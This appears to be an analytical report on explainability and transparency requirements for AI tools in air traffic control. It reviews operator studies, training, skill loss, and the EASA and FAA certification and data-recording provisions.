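Ratings of understanding can mislead, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Zou (2025) instead tested understanding with questions that had right answers. Forty staff and students who weren't experts in route-planning algorithms each studied one of two such algorithms. They placed obstacles on a map, watched how the route changed, and answered eight questions, such as whether the algorithm always finds the shortest path. They then did this four more times, seeing more of the algorithm's inner workings each time.

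Correct answers rose from 32 to 54 per cent for one algorithm and from 47 to 63 per cent for the other. Average confidence rose from about 58 to 74 out of 100, and it rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Zou also reports Kendall's W, which measures how consistent a pattern is across people on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.31 and 0.21 for correct answers but 0.63 and 0.59 for confidence, so the extra information raised confidence much more consistently than it raised accuracy.

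Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because all participants saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times. A control group that repeated the questions without new information would have shown how much practice contributed.

### What people look at when automation fails

In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) asked 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts what they would want to see while supervising automated drone traffic near an airport. Both groups valued information about the situation, such as predicted distances, more than information about the algorithm's inner workings. The effect size was about 0.9 in each group, on a scale where 1 means every difference pointed the same way. Information about the inner workings seemed more useful to them when the automation failed to find a route.

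Zou then checked this against what people did. Sixteen drone experts and researchers supervised up to 16 drones and 4 crewed aircraft in five-minute runs, and could press buttons to see eight kinds of information. In half the runs, the route planner failed to find a path for one drone, and participants could steer that drone themselves. They relied most on the predicted closest approach between a drone and a crewed aircraft. They opened the step-by-step record of the algorithm's search in only about 6 per cent of runs.

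When the planner failed, participants switched on additional displays, one showing where the drone could still fly with its remaining battery and another showing the area the algorithm had already searched. The searched area gave them hints about where a solution might lie. In the simpler failure, 15 of the 16 participants solved the problem with each of the two algorithms tested. In the harder one, 11 or 12 did, depending on the algorithm. Some participants were puzzled by a failure until they noticed a new aircraft on the map crossing the drone's route. They had often missed the message in the corner of the screen announcing it.

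This is a good example of an algorithm's inner workings being useful during operations. But all participants had the same buttons, so the experiment shows what they chose to look at and can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Both planners were also conventional search methods, whose progress can be shown on a map, unlike a neural network's weights.

### Outcomes that don't move together

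*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a systematic review of safety-critical fields, treats the three outcomes in its title separately. This matters because a display can leave one of them unchanged and make another worse. Bond, for example, tested three levels of transparency in a fishing task that people did with autonomous systems. Performance and situation awareness stayed the same, but workload got worse and participants became overwhelmed.

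| Outcome | What happened with more transparency |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Self-ratings in ARTIMATION hardly moved (3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5 for black box, heat map and storyboard); no effect in Bond's task |
| Workload | No significant effect in MAHALO; worse in Bond's task |
| Speed | No significant effect on response time in MAHALO; slower decisions, according to ARTIMATION's experts |
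| Trust | No significant difference between ARTIMATION's displays |
| Acceptance | No significant overall effect on accepting advice in MAHALO; less willingness to use the tool in ARTIMATION |
| Appropriate reliance | Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION reports it |

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes transparency as an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. But transparency doesn't guarantee such supervision, because a navigator may correctly interpret why the system recommends turning to starboard and still not notice that it has failed to detect a small boat.

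Zou and Borst cite experiments suggesting that transparency improves performance when one person directs several drones or plans missions for several uncrewed vehicles. This may be partly because someone planning a mission can usually compare alternatives before the vehicles move.

### How an explanation can make a good controller worse

Appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, is the most important outcome for safety. An explanation can cause over-reliance, the failure to reject wrong advice, by making all advice more convincing.

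Suppose a conflict tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and controllers who refuse its advice find a safe solution of their own in 98 per cent of cases. Without explanations, they accept 80 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. A persuasive explanation raises both figures by 10 points. An informative one also makes right advice easier to accept, but lets controllers recognise most of the wrong advice. These are the results for 10,000 conflicts:

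| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| All advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 82% |
| Safe results | 9,552 | 9,472 | 9,864 |
| Unsafe results | 448 | 528 | 136 |

The persuasive explanation leads to 80 more unsafe results than no explanation. Controllers accept more wrong advice, which adds 98 unsafe results. They also accept more right advice, but this prevents only 18, because they would have solved nearly all of those conflicts anyway.

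More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *h* the share of cases in which people find a safe solution without advice, and *d* the increase in the acceptance rate, assumed equal for right and wrong advice. The share of safe results changes by *d*(*p* − *h*). In the example, this is 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.98), or −0.008.

The effect of a persuasive explanation therefore depends on who receives it. An explanation that leads to 80 fewer safe results in 10,000 for experts would lead to 100 more for students who find a safe solution only 80 per cent of the time. A developer who tested the display only on students could conclude that it makes air traffic safer, and then install it for experienced controllers, whose decisions it would make worse.

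The formula assumes that people do as well on the conflicts the tool gets wrong as on those it gets right. This is probably false, because some conflicts are hard for everyone. But the persuasive explanation would help the experts in the example only if, working alone, they solved fewer than 18 per cent of the conflicts the tool gets wrong.

Without the tool, the same controllers would produce 9,800 safe results. The tool increases that number only with the informative explanation. In the other two cases, it might still save them work, but fewer results would be safe.

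### Explanations that look different when the advice is wrong

To help an operator tell right advice from wrong, an explanation has to differ visibly between the two. For example, "The network gave most weight to closing speed" could accompany a safe turn or a dangerous one. A warning that the turn would leave only 4.8 miles between aircraft, less than the required separation, could accompany only a bad turn, provided that a separate and reliable calculation supplies the figure.

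The experiments fit this distinction fairly well, although none was designed to test it. In MAHALO, controllers could compare the target distance with their own standards, and some changed the advice as a result. Participants in Zou's experiment could see why the planner had failed, because the map showed a new aircraft whose route crossed the drone's. ARTIMATION's longer displays mostly gave experts more to read about conflicts they already understood.

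Time pressure mainly limits the usefulness of long explanations. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023), by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, combines the lessons of MAHALO and ARTIMATION, which the team presented to EASA experts. It recommends transparency for tasks without time pressure. For urgent tasks, it considers it sufficient to show the resulting distance between the aircraft. A controller can read that figure in about a second, and it is the one most likely to reveal a bad turn.

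### Counting the wrong advice that people accept

A transparency requirement meant to improve decisions should call for separate measures of how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It should also call for a count of safe results, since an operator who rejects a bad turn may order a worse one. The overall acceptance rate is a poor substitute for these measures. In the example, it is higher with the persuasive explanation (86 per cent) than with the informative one (82 per cent), although the persuasive explanation leads to almost four times as many unsafe results. Ratings of trust and understanding can also mislead, because a convincing explanation of wrong advice can raise both.

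A test of whether transparency improves decisions has to include wrong advice. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) used a simulated ship task with a decision aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. The aid sometimes showed a confidence figure linked to the actual difficulty of the situation, which was meant to stop people from following its recommendations regardless of how reliable they were.

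An experiment with 20 or 30 people can confirm that an explanation helps a great deal, but it could easily miss one that does moderate harm. Testers need about 385 independent decisions about wrong advice with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40 to 50 per cent, but only about 30 to detect a fall from 40 to 10 per cent. Recruiting more people helps more than giving each person more cases of wrong advice, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

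The planted errors should resemble those the tool makes in service, which often look plausible, and there shouldn't be too many, because participants who see a bad proposal every few minutes will start checking everything. A controller who hasn't seen one for months probably won't, so even a careful test is likely to underestimate over-reliance.

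## What explanations does training need?

Controllers may rarely see the conflict tool make a dangerous proposal at work. Suppose, as before, that it makes one in every 10,000 conflicts, and that a controller handles 20 conflicts a shift and works 200 shifts a year. That controller will see a dangerous proposal about once every two and a half years, too rarely to learn to recognize one. In a simulator, an instructor can show a trainee 20 of them in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk, even if the trainee accepts them all.

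Trainees also have time to read, and the planners in the TAPAS trial used the detailed explanations mainly while learning the tool. Training should give people an accurate "mental model", a general picture of what the tool usually does and where it goes wrong. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) links inaccurate mental models to most of the problems drivers have when a car hands back control. Drivers who underestimate a system may not use it at all.

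### The trainer's file and the trainee's lesson

A trainer needs to know far more about the conflict tool than a trainee should have to remember.

| Subject | What the trainer needs | What the trainee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical strategies | Which instructions the tool prefers in each kind of traffic, and how often | Two or three habits to expect |
| Known failures | Every kind the developer has found, how common it is, and whether the tool gives any warning | What each one looks like on the screen, and how to respond |
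| Practice cases | Recorded traffic with the tool's proposal, its result and a safe alternative | The traffic first, and the answers afterwards |
| Changes | What a new version does differently, and which lessons are out of date | A short update before using the new version |

For example, the method behind the TAPAS conflict tool doesn't account for differences in aircraft performance. The trainer needs to know which aircraft in the sector this affects, and needs recorded cases where the tool proposes an altitude the aircraft can't reach. The trainee only needs to get into the habit of checking the aircraft's maximum altitude before accepting a climb.

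The trainer's file can go out of date even if nobody changes the tool. In SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), the UK aviation authority reviewed an assistant for en-route controllers and found no mechanism for detecting "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability as conditions change. Trainers could therefore keep teaching strengths the tool no longer has.

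### Replaying a decision and trying to break it

Mallard is an experimental air traffic program from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how Mallard sorts conflicts into 36 classes by the aircraft's vertical movement, headings and relative speeds. Each class has a ranked list of solutions. Mallard simulates the first and tries the next if the first leads to new conflicts that Mallard can't resolve.

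After an exercise, an instructor and a trainee can go back through the traffic and see how Mallard classified each conflict, which solution it chose and how the plan changed. For live work, the designers propose a much sparser display with planned paths, instructions ready to issue and alerts. They have built prototypes of both displays but haven't yet tested them with controllers.

The replay can show Mallard's real reasons because people wrote its rules. A replay of the TAPAS network could show the traffic, the proposal and the result, but any reasons would have to come from an imperfect imitation of the network (a "surrogate model"), like the planning tool's decision trees.

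Trainees can learn something about a program's weaknesses even when it doesn't give its reasons. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two other Bluebird programs handle simulated traffic, as reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The screen marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its decision. The rule-based program, Hawk, marked two aircraft because one was catching up with the other at 12 knots. At that rate it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles, and the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

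The controllers couldn't work out why one program, Hawk, kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. The other program, Falcon, showed complete plans for every aircraft, which the controllers found useful but hard to take in. These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues report no test of whether the controllers could then predict what either program would do.

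In a more demanding exercise, trainees solve the conflict themselves before they see the tool's answer. The trainer then has to distinguish differences of style from mistakes. Turning the eastbound aircraft right instead of the northbound one is a difference of style, because the aircraft stay the same distance apart. A trainee who turns the northbound aircraft left needs to see why that leaves too little distance.

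Trainees can also move aircraft and see whether the tool's proposal changes. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on a simulation of British airspace, suggests "counterfactual" explanations, which give the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision. A trainee can look for that change by hand. If the trainee moves the northbound aircraft back from 60 to more than 64 miles from the crossing point, it arrives second, and a left turn leaves more room than a right turn. At 68 miles, a left turn leaves about 11 miles and a right turn about 5.3. If the tool still proposes a right turn there, the trainee has found a weakness without knowing anything about the network's weights.

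### Choosing the moments worth watching

Nobody can watch a year of traffic to learn how a tool behaves, so someone has to select examples. Researchers call a learned system's overall way of choosing actions its "policy", and a selection that conveys it a "policy summary". In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the moments when the choice matters most. It gives each situation *s* an importance score:

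I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the Q-value, or expected future reward, of option *a*. If the values of the possible instructions in quiet traffic range from 9.8 to 10, the score is 0.2. If a right turn has a value of 9 and a left turn −5, the score is 14. The summary consists of short clips around the moments with the highest scores, and a variant avoids near-duplicates.

The method has a serious weakness for safety training because the scores come from the network's own estimates. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous turn as highly as the safe ones, the score is low and the summary omits that moment. A trainer should therefore add failures that testers have found by other means.

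*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with summaries that a language model wrote from records of 50 runs. The software agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. About three-quarters of the 192 participants thought the text was better for understanding an agent's behaviour. Each participant then saw only text or only clips, and had to choose which of three short videos showed the agent in the summary. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For one agent, the text group was significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

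The written summaries also contained errors. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked them point by point and gave them an average correctness score of 0.82 out of 1. A trainer would have to check such a summary before teaching from it.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found almost the reverse pattern. Summaries of how several agents work together helped people answer questions about the agents' behaviour, but people rated them little better than simpler summaries that showed each agent's most likely actions separately. Showing the actions separately can mislead. For example, the conflict tool's most common instruction for one aircraft might never occur together with its most common instruction for the other. In both experiments, people's preferences poorly predicted what they had learned.

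The right examples also depend on how people reason from them. Some people might expect the tool to do what it did in the most similar case, while others might infer its goal and predict from that. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that choosing examples to match their reasoning can improve their predictions.

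*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) expresses doubt that people will study critical examples long enough to form a good mental model. This worry is reasonable for car buyers but less so for controllers, whose employers can require them to take a course and a final test.

### Practice and takeovers

Predicting what a system will do is easier than taking over from it. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. Drivers who had taken over before and were familiar with automated vehicles were notably less likely to react dangerously late. Familiarity reduced the mental effort of takeovers that drivers chose to make, but had no significant effect on the effort of takeovers that the car required.

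These drivers gained experience without being given explanations, so the result supports time in a simulator but doesn't show whether explaining the car's limits would have helped further. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same hours of practice, show one group replays with explanations, and then test both on failures that neither had seen.

### EASA asks for awareness, controllers ask to practise

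EASA's 2024 concept paper recommends awareness training for everyone involved with an AI system, including top management, and for instructors, examiners and inspectors. The training should cover subjects such as basic AI concepts, automation levels, human factors and security. Organisations should identify the competencies needed to work with the system and adapt their training (ORG-07), and operators' licences and certificates should take AI into account (ORG-08). Under two of the ethics objectives, the developer should address gaps in training (ET-07) and assess the risk that people will lose skills, then reduce it through training (ET-08).

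None of these provisions requires the developer to give trainers a list of the tool's failures or a set of practice cases. The annex's "Training" section doesn't either, because it covers using AI to deliver and assess aircrew training. The annex's initial list of air traffic management rules that may need adapting includes technicians' qualification training but not controllers' training.

IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that controllers currently get no formal training in AI. They want to learn how to check its judgements and how to find and correct its mistakes, but not how to program it. IFATCA also calls for a refresher course at least once a year, which would not affect a controller's qualification.

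IFATCA's emphasis on teaching people to find mistakes seems better than teaching general awareness. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but knowing that AI makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to recognise one.

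### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres, and Zhou (2025) summarises their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures done without AI (Sánchez). The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. All of them had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (The Hospitalist).

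AI may not have caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The drop was also larger in centres that started with higher rates. Chance could explain part of this difference, because unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

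*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

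The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work without the tool. The Polish situation is more relevant to air traffic control, because a controller whose tool fails mid-shift has been relying on it until that moment.

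The Norwegian trial also provides evidence about learning. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found that almost no improvement remained once the AI was removed. The AI marked where to look on the screen, which helped these doctors while they were using it but didn't make them noticeably better at finding polyps on their own. It didn't explain what to look for, and the trial can't show whether an explanation would have made the improvement last.

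### Practice with the tool switched off

Reading explanations can't maintain a skill that controllers don't use. A controller who reads why a right turn works only has to recognise a solution. If the tool fails, the controller must spot the conflict among many aircraft and think of a solution, which is the skill Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

Explanations can make unaided practice more useful. If controllers work through recorded traffic with the tool off and then compare their solutions with the tool's, an instructor can see which conflicts they now miss or solve late. A good description of what the tool does also helps the instructor decide what to practise, because controllers no longer do the tasks that the tool always does.

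IFATCA proposes a fallback for air navigation providers that don't offer enough training. If controllers' skills decline and the system then fails, the provider should reduce traffic to a level the controllers can still handle. But a lower limit doesn't remove the aircraft already in the sector. If controllers who once managed 15 aircraft unaided can now manage only 12, and the tool fails with 15 in the sector, they immediately have three more than they can handle. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep normal traffic at 12, which gives up capacity the tool may have been meant to add, or pay for enough practice to bring the controllers back to 15.

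## What must developers, certifiers and accident investigators be able to see?

A controller can refuse the conflict tool's right turn without knowing how the network arrived at it. Developers want to know why some proposals are bad, certifiers must decide whether the rest are good enough, and investigators examine accidents. All three need data and records that no controller sees. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers these needs in nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, addressed to the "applicant" (whoever asks for approval). EASA expects to need the objectives at every AI level and to scale them mainly by criticality.

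| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Example for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except operators who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise | Developers, certifier, technicians, investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs | The certifier needs to know which traffic produces bad proposals |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods for explaining the model, its outputs or both | Move one aircraft at a time and record when the proposal changes |
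| EXP-04 | Build in a measure of confidence in the output | Estimated probability that the turn leaves 5 miles |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | Flag an aircraft type that the training data lacked |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Calculate the separation that each proposed turn would leave |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays above a set level | Flag proposals below 95 per cent |
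| EXP-08 | Add the monitoring results to the recorded data | Log each flag and its time |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve data that explain the system's behaviour | Keep each radar update with the resulting proposal |

EXP-01 lets the applicant decide who is on the list. A developer could therefore add trainers, who are not among EASA's own four groups, but the objective does not require it.

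### Three purposes

Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect residual bias, and show that the system has no unintended behaviour.

Learned systems lack traceability, but developers can partly make up for this by showing that the proposals depend on the right inputs in the right way. One test is to rotate the whole traffic picture by 90 degrees, so that the eastbound aircraft flies north and the northbound one flies west. All the distances stay the same, so a network that has learned the geometry should propose the same turn for the same aircraft. If it doesn't, something other than the geometry has influenced the output, perhaps the directions in which the Spanish traffic happened to run.

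Residual bias is systematic error that remains after the developer has checked the data and trained the model. Suppose the tool fails in one of every 10,000 conflicts between level aircraft but in one of every 20 conflicts that involve a descending aircraft, and that 2 per cent of conflicts involve one. In 10,000 test conflicts it would fail about 11 times, a success rate of 99.9 per cent. About ten of those failures would come from the 200 conflicts with a descending aircraft, but a certifier who sees only the overall rate could not know this.

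Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, looked for bias inside a network that locates four reference points of a runway in a camera image. Another program can use these points to work out the aircraft's position, and an error of more than two pixels can put that position wrong by hundreds of metres. The team broke the network's internal numbers down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way in images from all four of their sources (two simulators and two collections of satellite images), and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour. The last step of the network relied almost entirely on content.

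This is a good kind of evidence to show a certifier, because the test could have gone badly for the developer. But if all four sources share a flaw that real camera images lack, the method will class that flaw as content.

Showing the absence of unintended behaviour is the hardest of the three, since neither tests nor explanations of individual outputs can cover every input. Systems with a complete specification are an exception. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with simplified versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Its designers had already calculated the best advice for each combination of distance, bearing, heading and time, and stored it in a table. The full system's tables are too large for current flight management computers, which have about half a gigabyte of memory, while even a heavily reduced table for one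 version takes more than 2 gigabytes.

The team therefore trained small networks to imitate the table and compared them with it at every entry. The best designs got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. A small second table holds the correct advice for the rest, and the system checks it before using the network. The combination gives the specified advice at every entry, but it is not guaranteed to do so between entries, and it keeps any mistakes in the original table.

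The conflict tool has no table of correct answers, and checking every case becomes impractical as aircraft are added. If distance is divided into 50 steps, bearing and relative heading into 72 each, and each aircraft's speed into 20, two aircraft can form about 104 million combinations. A computer that checks a million a second would finish in under two minutes. A third aircraft multiplies the number by about 5 million, so the same computer would need 17 years.

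For EXP-03, EASA gives examples of methods from a 2021 study with the company Daedalean. To explain a whole model, developers can generate the inputs that most strongly activate part of the network. To explain one output, they can use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced that output. EASA calls these examples illustrative, and they suit networks that analyse images. A developer of a conflict tool would have to choose other methods and show that they are reliable.

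### The W-shaped process

EASA places all of this within learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. As *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it, one V covers design and validation, and the other covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will run the model. For the conflict tool, the steps would be roughly these:

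1. Write the requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect and check the traffic data, and set some aside for testing.
3. Choose a type of network and train it.
4. Test the trained network on the data set aside.
5. Convert the network into software for the control centre's computers.
6. Repeat the tests on the converted network.
7. Check the component against the original requirements, and have someone independent check the data and the training.

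Conversion needs its own tests because it can change the model. If the network scores the right turn at 0.504 and the left turn at 0.496, a rounding error of 0.01 in one score can reverse the proposal. EASA therefore wants developers to look for residual bias in the trained model, the converted one, or both.

A certifier also has to see how the developer used the test data. If 20 versions of the network each have an expected 11 failures in 10,000 conflicts, the best of them will typically show about five by luck alone. A developer who tries all 20 on the same test data and reports only the best result will therefore typically report about half the true failure rate. The certifier can't distinguish this result from an honest one without the history of the tests.

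According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 03 calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability, because the developer can at least show that an output arose under conditions the system was built to handle. The definition of those conditions is therefore very important. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes deriving this definition in steps, from a description of how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and a breakdown of its functions. For the conflict tool, that should reveal early whether controllers expect it to handle descending traffic.

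EASA considers explainability "impractical" unless learning assurance has first given confidence in the system's performance and intended behaviour. This is reasonable. If the training data contained wrong altitudes for one type of aircraft, an explanation could correctly show that the network relied on altitude, but the network's proposal would still be bad. Developers also need requirements before they can use an explanation to find departures from them.

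But "impractical" is too strong. Developers often use explanations to find faults in models that nobody should yet have confidence in, and EASA expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, so explanation and assurance depend on each other. EASA also concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inside of a complex model transparent enough, particularly for neural networks.

### Monitoring after approval

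Approval is based on the conditions that the developer tested, so someone has to notice when conditions change. EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The software can flag a speed or height outside the tested limits with a simple range check, but changes in distribution are easier to miss. If a new arrival route raises the share of conflicts with a descending aircraft from 2 to 10 per cent, the tool in the earlier example will fail about 51 times in 10,000 conflicts instead of 11. Every aircraft would still pass the range check, so only a count over days or weeks would reveal the change.

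Output monitoring under EXP-06 can catch a bad turn whatever its cause, as long as the radar data are correct. Confidence monitoring under EXP-07 catches only errors the network makes with low confidence.

Valentin and colleagues argue that these checks leave a gap, because a runway image may lie within the design domain and the network's answer may look plausible even though the network has not recognised the runway. Their additional monitor looks for the internal patterns that should appear when the network does recognise it. In a test on an artificial set of images, the monitor used 34 of the 512 patterns and would correctly rank a random pair of one usable and one unusable image 96 per cent of the time.

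They present this as an answer to EASA's objectives on a system's representation of its situation. This reading is generous, because those objectives come from EASA's human factors guidance and mainly concern cooperation between people and machines. The monitor could still help a developer by showing which images the network had failed to interpret correctly, as well as which answers were wrong.

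### The FAA puts explainability under research

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the same problem as EASA, the lack of traceability, but proposes a different solution. It has no counterpart to EXP-01 through EXP-09 and lists the explainability of AI systems as a topic that needs more research.

The FAA suggests a possible framework in which a developer would have to demonstrate three properties. "Intent" means that the stated requirements describe what people need from the system, "correctness" means that the system meets those requirements, and "innocuity" means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity is close to what EASA means by the absence of unintended behaviour, but EASA expects explanations to help demonstrate it.

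The FAA also foresees an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes. Black-box validation is reasonable for a system like Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, whose errors would do little harm. It is less convincing when nobody can list a system's harmful outputs in advance, because testers don't know what to look for. Research into innocuity will probably depend on research into explainability.

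On monitoring, the roadmap raises the question of why a backup system that can guarantee safe results isn't the main system. The developer of the conflict tool would need to answer this. One possible reason is that a conventional program would always find a safe turn but send aircraft on longer detours.

The roadmap covers aircraft, but the conflict tool would run on the ground. A separate FAA research plan covers the US airspace system and similarly concludes that existing software practices address neither learning from data nor explainability.

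In the roadmap, the FAA also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance before use. Nobody can approve each version of a learning system separately, and the FAA treats these systems as a lower priority. It thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

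### An industry standard still in draft

Both authorities are relying on ARP6983/ED-324, a draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, to set out detailed practices for learning assurance. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, authorities are expected to recognise ARP6983/ED-324 as a means of compliance.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot on the standard and aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE has since moved the target to the end of 2026.

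According to SAE International and EUROCAE, its first issue will also be limited to models that are trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than development assurance level C, which in aircraft corresponds to failures with "major" consequences, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Developers can't use the standard if the hazard assessment results in a higher level. Similar ceilings apply to air traffic systems.

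The network in the TAPAS prototype falls outside this scope because the team trained it by reinforcement learning. The committee has left that method to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans to publish only a report on the gaps, in June 2027. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a Project Bluebird program that has already learned to manage simulated traffic this way, and names explainability as the goal of its assurance work. For now, a developer using reinforcement learning would have to agree on suitable evidence with the authority case by case.

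### Who uses the recorded data

EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data, which differ in who needs the data and how quickly.

| Use | Who does it | Typical question about the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety in operation | The organisation that uses the system, here the air navigation provider | Do controllers accept proposals that they should refuse? |
| Continuing safety assessment | The developer or other holder of the approval | Does today's traffic still resemble the training data? |
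| Official accident investigation | The safety investigation authority | What led to this loss of separation? |

The monitoring in the first row resembles what airlines already do when they analyse flight data for signs of risk long before anything goes wrong. For this monitoring and for continuing assessment, EASA wants enough data to detect each deviation from expected behaviour and establish its nature, time and severity. The data should also show the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, where possible, before it. Analysts must be able to follow trends over longer periods to notice the growing share of descending aircraft.

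Official investigators try to prevent further accidents, not to establish guilt. They need a fuller record because they don't know beforehand which details will matter. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct all inputs and outputs in chronological order, identify when communication or cooperation between the operator and the system broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain the event. This may require voice recordings or images of what the operator did at the workstation.

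EXP-08 adds monitoring results only to the data for the first two uses, and EASA's list for investigators doesn't mention them. An investigator would want to know whether the tool had flagged unfamiliar traffic a minute before the event. The omission is probably an oversight, and developers can easily work around it because EASA allows a single recording system to serve several uses.

Investigators must also be able to read what they retrieve. EASA asks for the tools and documents needed to convert recordings into a form that people can analyse. Conventional flight recorders already raise this problem. In January 2026, replying to a recommendation from Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU, 2025), EASA said it knew the matter well and referred to a 2019 proposal to ensure that investigators can convert raw recorder data into flight parameters. The conversion is harder with a neural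 network, because a complete record of its input may be a file of several thousand unlabelled numbers that an investigator cannot interpret.

The conflict tool can store its data on ordinary servers in the control centre, whereas systems on board an aircraft need memory that survives a crash and equipment for finding it afterwards. If a snapshot of the traffic takes 100 kilobytes and the tool receives one every 30 seconds, a year of inputs fills about 105 gigabytes, so cost is a poor reason not to keep them.

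### Reconstructing a loss of separation

Suppose the two aircraft on crossing tracks pass only 4.3 miles apart. The radar tracks show that the northbound aircraft did turn right by 10 degrees, but only 6 minutes and 15 seconds after the tool should have given its first warning. On the radio recording, the controller gives the instruction 5 minutes and 50 seconds after that warning was due, and the aircraft takes a normal 25 seconds to respond. To keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, the controller would have had to give the instruction about 43 seconds earlier.

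The investigator therefore knows that the instruction came some 43 seconds too late, and has to find out why. These are the records needed:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Radar tracks and flight plans exactly as the tool received them | Whether the tool had correct and current data |
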